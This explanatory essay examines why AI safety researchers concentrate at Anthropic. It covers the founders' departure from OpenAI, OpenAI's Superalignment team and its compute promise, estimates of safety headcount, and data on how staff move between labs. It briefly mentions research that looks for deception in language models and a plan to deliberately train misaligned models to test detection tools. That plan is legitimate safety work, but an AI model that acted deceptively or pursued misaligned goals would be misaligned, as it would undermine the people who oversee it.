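# Why AI safety researchers cluster at particular labs, and what the clustering does

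## Who safety researchers are and how the present clusters formed

AI safety research is technical work that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Some researchers test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and others build safeguards against misuse. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

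Much of this work happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Safety researchers seem to cluster, meaning that one employer's share of them is well above its share of frontier AI staff or development. People usually name Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, as that employer. Anthropic is also the standard example of a safety-first lab, a frontier lab that presents safety as its founding purpose. That label describes what a company claims about itself, and OpenAI once made much the same claim. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation of April 2026, said OpenAI had abandoned a "safety-first founding mission" as it grew.

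### Who counts as a safety researcher

Few people would dispute that someone whose job is to look for signs of deception in a language model is a safety researcher, but other cases are less clear. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told a Stanford audience that "AI safety" had become a somewhat overloaded term, in a talk published by McDowell (2026). She uses the term broadly, to cover chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, but also user wellness, child safety, misinformation and election integrity. By that definition, a content-policy specialist who drafts rules about election falsehoods works on safety, and perhaps so do the security engineer who guards the model files and the reliability engineer who reduces the rate of false answers.

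OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a narrower scope. It announced a team to align AI systems much smarter than people, and described the company's existing work on bias, disinformation, misuse and the safety of ChatGPT as separate.

Even within technical research, people have long disagreed about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) counts as safety research. In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second one scores highly. This makes the model better behaved, but also much easier to sell. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) acknowledged the dispute and argued that RLHF was safety research, because later safety techniques depended on it and because useful alignment work gives developers a reason to invest in more.

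Anthropic sorts research into capabilities (making models better at any task), "alignment capabilities" (new methods for training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, such as RLHF) and "alignment science" (checking whether those methods worked). The middle category blurs the line between safety and capability research. Dario Amodei, Daniela's brother and Anthropic's chief executive, said in a 2025 podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025) that safety and capability are very hard to work on separately. He said his team at OpenAI had scaled up the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 in order to study RLHF, which did not work on smaller models. If he is right, the people who built GPT-3 could be counted as either safety or capability researchers, and a company that wants to look serious about safety benefits from counting them as safety researchers. Comparing two labs' headcounts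 makes sense only if the same rule was applied to both.

### Where they work

Frontier labs are one of four main kinds of employer, and they can offer researchers access to frontier models and a great deal of compute (the processing power for training and running models). When OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant for outside alignment research, it argued that labs are uniquely placed to do work that needs both. Anthropic goes further, arguing that paying customers can send a model questions and read its answers, but research on its internals or its training requires developing frontier models in-house. Outsiders can do some of this research on models whose developers publish the trained weights, so the labs' advantage is largest for work that needs the newest closed models.

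The other three kinds are nonprofits, universities and government institutes. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, which measures what AI systems can do, are funded mostly by philanthropy and have no model of their own to sell. University groups can pursue ideas with no near-term product, and they train the students whom the other organisations want to hire. The best-known government body is the UK AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models and also funds researchers elsewhere. It created the Alignment Project, the fund that received OpenAI's grant. OpenAI's stated reason for the grant was that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that some conceptual work can proceed outside the labs. OpenAI also has an interest in maintaining the small pool of researchers it hires from, though that is not a reason to doubt its statement.

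### From DeepMind and OpenAI to Anthropic

In the mid-2010s the industry had few safety researchers. Some worked at DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, and others soon worked at OpenAI, which started as a nonprofit in late 2015. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, tried unsuccessfully to recruit Dario Amodei for the original team. Amodei joined in mid-2016 because he was impressed by the people OpenAI had assembled, according to a Wall Street Journal story that To Vima republished in 2026. Earlier that year, while at Google, he had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on how learning systems can go wrong by accident. Guo, Ao and colleagues (2026) trace Anthropic's outlook to that paper in *Anthropic*, a company profile for the investment firm Contrary.

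In June 2017 six researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published the paper that established RLHF as a way to train deep-learning systems. Their later careers give a fair picture of the field. Amodei and Tom Brown co-founded Anthropic, Paul Christiano left OpenAI to start a nonprofit, and Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and eventually to Anthropic.

In 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company, which could pay investors a limited return, and accepted a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Amodei's team built GPT-2 and then GPT-3, and OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020.

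On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues for a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he looked forward to years of collaboration, and Amodei told staff that both sides shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work).

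Counts of how many people left vary by source and by the period covered. Daniela Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, says seven founders left and others followed shortly afterwards. The Journal reported that the two siblings left, along with nearly a dozen others within weeks. Guo and colleagues name eight co-founders and say that 14 people eventually followed Dario Amodei. They were by no means all safety researchers in a narrow sense. Anthropic says that members of its founding team worked out the scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with size, data and compute, and led the effort to train GPT-3. OpenAI lost some of its best capability researchers in the same month.

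### Why the founders left

Journalists at first tended to give commercial reasons for the split. During OpenAI's boardroom crisis of November 2023, The Information wrote that Amodei and others had worried that the company was commercialising too quickly. Guo and colleagues cite a press report that tied the split to the Microsoft investment, and add that Jack Clark and Chris Olah, two of the founders, feared "industrial capture", in which one company comes to dominate AI.

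Amodei rejects this account. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* he said it was false that the group had left over the Microsoft deal or because they disliked commercialisation, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said they disagreed over how to bring powerful AI into the world, and how to make safety more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". In the 2025 interview he said that OpenAI's leaders had told a story about doing good that was useful for hiring, and that he had concluded over the years that it was not sincere. By June 2026, in a Bloomberg interview reported by Business Today (2026), he was describing the problem simply as a lack of shared vision and trust. His sister gave a gentler account, telling the Stanford audience that the founders were running towards something, not away from something.

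The Journal's reporters interviewed current and former employees of both companies and found a less flattering story, a long fight over power and credit. Amodei did not want Brockman to have any part in the language-model project. He was angry to learn that Brockman and Altman were going to meet Barack Obama and had not told him. When Altman came to his house in late 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. Fortune (2025), drawing on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, reported that both siblings had described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse".

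These reasons overlap more than they compete. Amodei argued in 2025 that safety depends on who decides when to release a model, how to govern the company and what to tell the public, and that training the model gives you no control over any of that. Somebody who believes this will fight about reporting lines, which will look like a power struggle from outside. The Obama meeting is harder to explain as a safety concern. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei also wrote a memo that contrasted "market" companies, which do good by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and deal with the dangers of AGI. His ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. The memo is decent evidence that he held the principle at the time and did not invent it later for the brand. On the other hand, the safety explanation is now worth a lot of money to the people who give it. His public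 statements have grown harsher as the two companies have become direct rivals, and the Journal reports that people inside Anthropic describe its brand as the "healthy alternative".

The founding is also weak evidence of what would draw a stranger to one lab over another, because the founders were a working team that moved together. Daniela Amodei says that she and her brother had managed all of their co-founders at OpenAI, that two of the others had been roommates, and that she had known two of them for about 15 years.

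### The nonprofits of 2021

Some people who wanted to work on safety in 2021 chose not to join a frontier lab. Christiano left OpenAI early that year and founded the Alignment Research Center, which worked on the theory of how to get a model to report what it has learned. The center later built a team to test models for dangerous abilities, which became METR in 2023. Redwood Research, in Berkeley, also started in 2021, and its first large project tried to train a language model never to write a passage in which somebody gets hurt.

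OpenAI was also hiring. Leike left DeepMind for OpenAI in 2021 and came to lead alignment work there. Within about a year of the split, researchers who had once worked in the same office or written a paper together were spread across Anthropic, a new nonprofit, OpenAI and DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, another of OpenAI's early safety leads, had moved to DeepMind in 2019.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

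OpenAI made its largest public bid for safety researchers on 5 July 2023, when it announced the Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. They worried that methods like RLHF, which depend on people judging a model's output, would stop working once the output was too hard for people to judge. They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run many copies of it. They would need a training method that works on tasks too hard for people to grade, a way to check the resulting model's behaviour and internals for problems, and a stress test in which they deliberately trained misaligned models to see whether their tools detected the misalignment.

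The announcement was also a job advertisement. It invited successful machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to switch fields, and offered as an incentive "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". That meant 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total had later grown to five times that amount, the promise would have covered 4% of it. OpenAI dedicated the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, not strictly to the new team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said that it expected many teams to contribute. Readers tended to miss these limits, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter described the team as having 20% of OpenAI's compute. Fortune (2024) later reported, citing half a dozen sources, that the team never received the promised share. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after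 both its leaders resigned.

### Anthropic's case for its own existence

In *Core views*, published in March 2023, Anthropic explained why people who believe frontier AI might be catastrophic would start another company to build it. It argued that AI could become transformative within a decade, and that nobody knows how to train very powerful systems to behave well. In Anthropic's view, progress on that problem requires experiments, because the space of possible failures is too large to explore by reasoning alone. It gave four reasons why those experiments need frontier models: some dangers may appear only in systems near human level; some safety methods work only on large models; researchers need to see how a method changes as models grow; and if large models do turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will have to come from large models. Anthropic concluded that there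 needed to be an institution that both works with such models and puts safety first.

Anthropic acknowledged that safety-minded work at the frontier may speed up the AI progress that worries the company. It said that it generally did not publish capabilities research. It also said that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before deploying it.

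The other half of the case, besides studying the frontier, is influence, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". A company adopts a good practice, the practice appeals to customers, the public and prospective employees, and rivals copy it so as not to lose them. In the Fridman interview he listed people's choice of where to work as one source of this pressure, and said that researchers are sophisticated and look at substance. So on Anthropic's own theory, clustering is part of how the company is supposed to change the industry, because rivals should improve partly in response to losing people.

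Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, found *Core views* unpersuasive. In his public working note *Anthropic*, he objected that it didn't discuss incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and didn't explain why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. The race to the top is at least an attempt to explain why other labs would pay attention. It does not address the incentives, and it may make them worse, because Anthropic has to stay commercially strong for other labs to copy it.

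### How a cluster might grow

The history up to 2023 suggests a process in four steps. Any of them could turn out to be weak.

1. Researchers who worry about AI prefer an employer that seems to share the worry. Both Anthropic's founding story and OpenAI's compute promise appealed to this preference.
2. Those who join make the place more attractive to the next person. Amodei went to OpenAI in 2016 partly because of who was already there, and he now argues that talented, committed people set the tone for one another at Anthropic.
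3. Recruiting channels turn the preference into a job. Brockman knew Daniela Amodei from the payments company Stripe, spent time at the San Francisco house that she shared with her brother, and later recruited her to OpenAI. The Superalignment announcement tried to reach people outside any such circle.
4. The companies that researchers leave lose colleagues, and perhaps some of their internal pressure for caution, which makes them less appealing to whoever is choosing next. This step is not automatic. OpenAI lost Amodei's group in 2020, hired Leike within months, and by 2023 was making the most conspicuous offer in the field.

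## How concentrated safety researchers are, and which way they move

The account above assumes that safety researchers gather at one lab. Checking this partly requires counting them, and the counts are rough.

### McAleese's count

Stephen McAleese published a detailed estimate of the field's size in September 2025, updating one he had made in 2022. He used Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to find organisations, then visited their websites himself. For each organisation he checked the team page, LinkedIn and recent output, and made what he called an "intuitive guess" at how many full-time equivalents (FTEs; two half-time people make one) did technical safety work. At the large companies he counted only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, so his figures leave out, for example, an engineer who spends two days a week on safeguards.

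One estimate puts the AI safety field at about 620 full-time equivalents in 68 active organisations, roughly twice its author's estimate for 2022. Another version of the same count gives 604 in 67 organisations.

| Employer | Technical safety staff (McAleese's estimate) | Share of the whole field | Share of the four companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 8.1% | n/a |
| Anthropic | 40 | 6.5% | 44% |
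| Google DeepMind | 30 | 4.8% | 33% |
| OpenAI | 15 | 2.4% | 17% |
| Meta | 5 | 0.8% | 6% |

The largest entry on his list is a government institute. METR, with 31 people, and Goodfire, an interpretability start-up with 29, each have about as many as Google DeepMind. Anthropic looks dominant only when compared with the other companies that train frontier models.

Anthropic's 6.5% share is fairly reassuring if the worry is that the company could change course and take most of the world's safety expertise with it. The split among the companies matters more to someone who worries that OpenAI or Meta might train powerful models with hardly anyone checking them. Anthropic has nearly three times as many safety researchers as OpenAI.

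Economists often measure how concentrated a split like this is with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of each employer's share and so gives large shares extra weight. For the four companies, the index is 0.44² + 0.33² + 0.17² + 0.06², or about 0.34. With four employers, it can range from 0.25, when all are the same size, to 1, when one employs everybody. Dividing 1 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized employers, which is about three here. For McAleese's whole list, the index is about 0.03, equivalent to some 30 equal-sized employers. Researchers are therefore widely spread across the field as a whole, while the split among the four companies is moderately uneven.

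### How much error the count can bear

Readers found several mistakes in the count. Apart Research, a nonprofit, appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Deleting either row changes Anthropic's share of the field only slightly, to between 6.6% and 6.9%.

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley raised a more serious objection, that McAleese had counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations and missed many others who do the same work in universities and elsewhere. McAleese had put CHAI at 10 people, and the researcher estimated 18. He added that many Chinese groups were missing, including some with "AI safety" in their names. The technical list has one group at Peking University and no Chinese company. McAleese agreed that he was using the number of staff at safety organisations to estimate the size of the field. If the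 field were twice as large as he estimated and his count of 40 at Anthropic were right, Anthropic's share would fall to about 3%.

The company figures are even less reliable, and errors in them matter more because the numbers are small. One reader thought that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. If it had exactly 40, DeepMind and Anthropic would tie at 40% of the four companies' total. The Herfindahl index would hardly change, because two teams of 40 are about as concentrated as a team of 40 and a team of 30. The index can therefore be used to show that a couple of employers have most of the people, but not that Anthropic has the largest team.

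Another reader was surprised that McAleese had found so few people at Anthropic and DeepMind. McAleese replied that he could be underestimating their numbers, since both companies had grown fast and might have many staff who work on safety some of the time.

### Safety staff against total staff

Whether Anthropic's lead amounts to clustering also depends on the size of each company.

Anthropic disclosed its size in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, which US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that, according to the filing, the workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026. If it grew at a steady rate, Anthropic had roughly 2,000 people when McAleese made his count. One of McAleese's readers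 cited a figure of about 3,000 for OpenAI.

On those numbers, full-time safety researchers made up about 2% of Anthropic's staff and 0.5% of OpenAI's. They were clustered at Anthropic, which had some 40% of the two companies' combined staff but 73% of their safety researchers. This result does not depend on the steady-growth assumption. Even if Anthropic had already reached 5,300 people in September 2025, safety researchers would have been 0.75% of its staff, still a larger share than at OpenAI.

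OpenAI's 15 is the least reliable figure. It would need to be 60 to bring OpenAI level with Anthropic, and an error that large would be surprising even in a count like this one. But 15 is probably too low. OpenAI said in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute to alignment, and an outsider counting full-time safety teams will miss more people at a company organised that way.

If Anthropic's safety staff had grown as fast as the rest of the company, the 40 would have become more than 100 by September 2026. It is unclear whether they did, because frontier labs have been adding many people who do no research. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm's study of tech hiring, found that across six frontier labs combined, 9.2% of staff worked in human resources and recruiting, 5.1% in finance and 2.3% in legal. A typical frontier lab may well employ several times as many recruiters as full-time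 safety researchers.

Spending would be another way to compare the companies. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, drawing on Reuters' account of a draft of the prospectus, reported that Anthropic did not disclose how much it had spent on safety research. Anthropic acknowledged in the draft that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. In a blog post, Anthropic said that safety had received 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026, and 12% of the part used for AI-driven research and development. Anthropic produced these figures itself, choosing the week and defining what counted as safety. They aren't directly comparable with the 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023, because the percentages have different bases.

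Outsiders can count papers more easily than people. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams reviewed the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, mainly to find out which approaches the companies were neglecting. Paper counts are an imperfect measure of where researchers work because companies differ in what they allow to be published. That problem has grown since 2024. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, August 2026) cites a Financial Times report that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. The new process made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in DeepMind's products, as much safety research could. DeepMind said that it remained committed to publishing. A later fall in its safety papers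 could therefore reflect either fewer safety researchers or stricter review.

### SignalFire's 8 to 1

The most quoted figures on Anthropic's pull concern movement between companies and come from SignalFire (2025), an earlier edition of the same firm's report. SignalFire found that engineers were 8 times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. The data come from Beacon, SignalFire's own database of some 650 million people. The firm also uses Beacon to find investments and help its portfolio companies hire, and a striking result is good publicity for it. The firm says that its retention figures rest on public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and do not always keep up to date.

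The number of people who move between two companies depends on the companies' sizes as well as on what their employees want. Suppose one company has 3,000 people and another has 1,000, and everyone at either has a 2% chance of moving to the other in a given year. On average, 60 people will move to the smaller company and 20 to the larger one, a ratio of 3 to 1, although nobody prefers either company.

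It is unclear whether SignalFire corrected for this. The phrase "8 times more likely" sounds like a rate per person, which would already account for size, but the method note mentions no adjustment. At least one news report took the ratio for a count of people. In *人才反向流動8倍差距！Anthropic憑什麼讓OpenAI工程師投靠？*, which relays a Business Insider story in Chinese, 王 wrote that for every 11 DeepMind employees who moved to Anthropic, one moved the other way.

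If the ratios are plain counts, we can estimate roughly how much of them company size explains. Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that Anthropic had grown from 85 to 300 people in less than a year, almost certainly 2023, while OpenAI had grown from 375 to 770. OpenAI was therefore 4.4 times as large as Anthropic at the start of that period and 2.6 times as large at the end. Dividing 8 by each of these figures gives a per-person ratio of about 1.8 to 3.1.

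The number of vacancies matters too. If people who change jobs choose among vacancies at random, the flow from OpenAI to Anthropic is proportional to OpenAI's staff times Anthropic's vacancies, and the reverse flow is proportional to Anthropic's staff times OpenAI's vacancies. If we use each company's growth that year as its number of vacancies, the expected ratio is 375 × 215 to 85 × 395, or about 2.4 to 1. With either baseline, size and hiring explain a good part of the 8 to 1 ratio, but a tilt towards Anthropic of perhaps two or three times remains. If SignalFire's ratio was already a rate per person, the tilt is stronger.

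The 11 to 1 ratio for DeepMind is larger but probably weaker evidence. When Anthropic had 85 people, a DeepMind staff of 935 would have been enough to produce that ratio without any preference for Anthropic, and DeepMind was probably at least that large. SignalFire conceded part of this, saying that some of the movement was to be expected because Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger, long-serving staff.

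All of these ratios may also rest on very few people. If Anthropic had 85 staff in early 2023 and a fifth of them left within two years, that is 17 departures to all destinations. If two of those 17 went to OpenAI, a ratio of 8 to 1 would mean that 16 people moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. One more departure to OpenAI would have cut the ratio to about 5 to 1. SignalFire did not publish the counts behind its ratios, so nobody outside the firm can tell how fragile they are.

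The flow of people between OpenAI and Anthropic runs mostly one way, but it is small. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, ranked the companies that Anthropic hires from most: Google (often DeepMind), Meta, Stripe, Microsoft, Amazon and Databricks. OpenAI is not among these six, and Anthropic is not among the ten companies on the corresponding list for OpenAI. Most people who join either lab seem to come from big tech firms and well-known start-ups.

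### Who stays

SignalFire also found that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These figures cover employees in general, while the 8 to 1 ratio covers engineers. According to Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, the figures are for people who joined between 2021 and early 2023. Some press reports were unclear about this. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, described them as people hired over the last two years, who could not yet have finished their second year.

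Anthropic's retention rate is based on around 85 people, so chance alone could move it by 8 or 9 percentage points in either direction. Its two-point lead over DeepMind is therefore too small to show a real difference. Its 13-point lead over OpenAI is harder to attribute to chance, but the OpenAI employees in the comparison were mostly in their second year between 2023 and early 2025, a period that included the boardroom crisis and the end of the Superalignment team.

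DeepMind's figure may also be flattering. Nolan wrote that the company reportedly held some AI researchers to noncompete clauses of six to twelve months, during which they drew their normal salaries without working. Someone waiting out a clause before joining a rival could still look like a DeepMind employee on LinkedIn. The same delay would hide part of the flow from DeepMind to Anthropic.

At most about 2% of Anthropic's present staff had joined by early 2023. Those early employees chose a small company with no chatbot on the market, whose main attraction was its purpose, so how long they stayed is a poor guide to how long the thousands who joined later will stay. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) left the newer AI labs out of its comparison of three- and four-year retention because they did not yet have enough history. SignalFire's 2026 report gave no new figures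 for individual labs, and the Pragmatic Engineer's review that year still used the 2025 figures.

### The 2026 figures

Nolan's August 2026 article has more recent data from Zeki Data, a British firm that analyses the movement of technical staff. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers and "members of technical staff" (several labs' title for almost all technical employees) at 10 companies. It left out managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff. Zeki's group is a closer match to the people who do safety research than SignalFire's, because SignalFire's August 2025 definition of an engineer covers software, infrastructure, data and machine-learning engineers but does not mention research scientists.

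Zeki found that Anthropic was the most common destination for researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months. It hired 25% of them, while Meta hired 21% and OpenAI 14%. Nolan doesn't report how many people moved from Anthropic to DeepMind, so these figures can't be used to update the 11-to-1 ratio.

Zeki also worked out how many people each company hires for every one who leaves. SignalFire had calculated a similar ratio for engineers in 2025, as Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* reported.

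| Company | Hires per leaver, engineers (SignalFire, 2025) | Hires per leaver, research and advanced engineering (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.68 | 22 (2025) |
| OpenAI | 2.18 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 2.07 | 3 (2025) |
| Google | 1.17 (whole company) | about 2 (DeepMind only, third quarter of 2026) |

Both firms rank the companies in the same order, but their figures for Anthropic differ by a factor of eight. A little algebra helps show which is more believable. If a company's staff grows by a fraction *g* in a year, and the number of people who leave is a fraction *d* of its starting staff, then its hires equal a fraction *g* + *d* of its starting staff. Hires per leaver are therefore (*g* + *d*)/*d*, or 1 + *g*/*d*.

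Anthropic's staff has been more than doubling each year. If it exactly doubled, *g* would be 1 and a ratio of 2.68 would make *d* about 0.6, so the year's leavers would equal 60% of the staff at the start of the year. That does not fit with SignalFire's finding that 80% of Anthropic's early employees stayed for two years, unless engineers leave far more often than other employees or the ratio measures something else. Zeki says that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year. With a ratio of 22, that makes *d* about 7%, which is compatible with 80% retention over two years.

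The same formula separates the effect of growth from the effect of departures. Zeki put OpenAI's growth at 97% a year, which with a ratio of 5.7 implies that about 21% leave each year. If OpenAI had grown as fast as Anthropic while still losing 21% a year, its ratio would have been about 8. Faster growth therefore explains only a small part of the gap between 5.7 and Anthropic's 22. Most of the gap comes from OpenAI losing people about three times as fast. The calculation is rough, because the growth rates look like averages over several years and the ratios are for 2025. Fast growth may also hold down departures for a while, since few people leave a job they have just started.

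DeepMind's ratio has fallen from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023, but the lab still hires about two people for every one who leaves. Zeki estimates that its technical staff is growing by 27% a year, though it is losing ground relative to Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepMind did not respond to Nolan's questions about the data.

### Safety researchers within these flows

Neither SignalFire nor Zeki reports safety researchers separately. Zeki did compare the specialisms of people joining and leaving DeepMind, and Nolan reports a net loss in language models and computer vision and a gain in robotics, but no figure for safety. McAleese's 90 safety researchers at the four companies would be about 0.4% of the people Zeki tracked. Even if they were all moving in the opposite direction to everyone else, the overall flow would barely change.

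Moves between labs probably aren't evenly balanced. Most of the well-known ones are to Anthropic, including Jan Leike's from OpenAI and security researcher Nicholas Carlini's from DeepMind. But these are a biased sample, because reporters write about famous people and about departures that come with a public complaint. A junior alignment researcher who moved quietly from Anthropic to DeepMind would not have made the news.

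Moves between labs may also matter less than they seem to. McAleese estimates that the field grew from about 300 technical researchers in 2022 to about 620 in 2025. Some of that increase is because he found more organisations the second time, but it still suggests that roughly half the people in the field had joined within the previous three years. A lab could build a much larger safety team than its rivals by hiring newcomers, without hiring anyone from OpenAI or DeepMind.

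## What safety researchers look for in an employer

Figures on hiring and departures show where people went, but not why. A safety researcher choosing between employers might care about whether the company shares their purpose, whether they trust its leaders and who their colleagues would be. They might also care about access to compute and unreleased models, influence over the company's decisions, freedom to publish, location and pay.

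Every frontier lab has compute, unreleased models and high salaries. These can explain why someone prefers a lab to a university, but not why they prefer Anthropic to OpenAI. Purpose, trust and colleagues may better explain that choice. The evidence on them comes partly from researchers' written accounts of their own moves, and partly from economists' studies of other kinds of workers.

### Schulman's and Carlsmith's reasons

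John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, left for Anthropic in August 2024. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*, quoted his farewell message, in which he said he wanted to concentrate on alignment, return to hands-on technical work and do research "alongside people deeply engaged with the topics I'm most interested in". He denied that OpenAI had failed to support alignment research, and said its leaders had been very committed to investing in it.

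The denial may have been politeness. OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team three months earlier, and a founder has friends at the company he is leaving and perhaps a financial stake in it. Taken at face value, the message is evidence that colleagues and the type of work mattered to him and that dissatisfaction with OpenAI did not. Five months later he left Anthropic for a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, for reasons Goldman could not establish.

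Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety among other causes, where he wrote long reports on the risk that AI systems will seek power. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explained that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's model spec, a document that sets out how the model should behave.

Carlsmith thought he was especially well placed to do this work. He had been writing about frontier AI from a distance for years, and wanted to see it up close and work with the people most likely to put alignment methods into practice. He expected to learn a lot even if he didn't stay. He also felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors because he thought better of its attitude to safety.

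He thought he could be right to join Anthropic even if it wasn't good for the world. He thought it probably was good, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He cared more about whether his own work there would do good, and he knew people doing valuable safety work at institutions he considered much more likely to be harmful.

Researchers who want to make the most difference could easily end up spread across labs, since a lab with 15 safety researchers may be a better choice for them than one with 40. They would still pick the larger team if they expected to get more done there, or if they thought its managers were more likely to act on the results. Carlsmith judged that his particular job was notably better at Anthropic. He took seriously the complaint that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the field's talent, and said he was mostly "biting the bullet" on that.

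Carlsmith also put the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future at 10% or more, and thought Anthropic might play an important role in that. He believed that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try. He did not think Anthropic should shut down on its own, because some of its competitors would carry on. One reader said his essay read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic. Another replied that Carlsmith weighed the arguments differently.

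Accounts like these are useful, but they come from an unusual group. Carlsmith already had a habit of explaining himself in public, and he showed his essay to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it. Somebody who moved for the money, or because their partner found a job in San Francisco, has little reason to write an essay about it. People who turned Anthropic down also rarely announce it.

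### Trust in a company's leaders

A shared purpose is worth less to a recruit if the company may drop it later. Carlsmith discussed several complaints of this kind about Anthropic. Some early investors seem to have got the impression that Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. Critics say that Anthropic has quietly weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more dangerous models require. Anthropic also used to have secret non-disparagement agreements, which stop former staff from criticising a company, but it has since abandoned them.

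Carlsmith thought the agreements were bad and the policy changes plausibly reasonable, though he had not examined them in detail. He said that breaking a commitment about the frontier would count against Anthropic, but he distinguished this from being sincerely reluctant for a while before giving way. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people in AI safety, includes a summary of a less forgiving critic's case. The critic argues that Anthropic's leaders are untrustworthy and that potential recruits should treat the company as a normal frontier lab racing to improve its models.

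Statements of principle don't help much, because an untrustworthy company would make the same ones. Decisions that cost a company money are better evidence. *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (Axios, 2026) mentions two possible examples. Anthropic lost government contracts after it refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology, and it limited access to Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking abilities, over safety concerns. But it is not clear that either decision cost Anthropic money overall. After the dispute with the military, the Claude app reached number one in US app stores. If caution attracts customers, outsiders will struggle to tell whether a company would sacrifice revenue for safety or has found that safety increases revenue. Carlsmith was wary of any argument for joining Anthropic that relied on it doing the right thing at a crippling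 commercial cost.

Trust seems to influence where safety researchers choose to work. Amodei has said that his group left OpenAI because of a lack of trust, and Carlsmith preferred Anthropic to its competitors largely because he trusted it more.

### Influence, publishing, compute and location

Carlsmith also hoped to have some influence. He listed things that a frontier lab is well placed to do, such as publishing evidence of alarming model behaviour and supporting the right regulation. He argued that people who want to slow AI down can sometimes achieve more from inside a lab than from outside. This shows that the prospect of influence attracted him, but not how much influence a recruit gets. That influence has probably shrunk as Anthropic has grown, since it is easier to be heard in a small company.

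Freedom to write was important enough to him that he negotiated terms beforehand. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there. He can write freely about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informally updated. He still expected some friction from social pressure and from being busy. He said that if he couldn't do roughly the public writing he wanted, he would see that as a strong reason to leave. A junior researcher might find it harder to get such terms.

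Compute and model access plausibly attract safety researchers, but there is less direct evidence for this. OpenAI put its 20% promise in a job advertisement, so it presumably expected compute to attract people. Schulman's message didn't mention compute, but he had no reason to move for it because OpenAI had plenty. About 85% of the researchers in McAleese's count work outside the four companies, mostly at organisations that train no frontier models. A great deal of safety research therefore goes on without a lab's resources, but the figure doesn't measure how many researchers prefer to work elsewhere, because some may have applied to a lab and been rejected.

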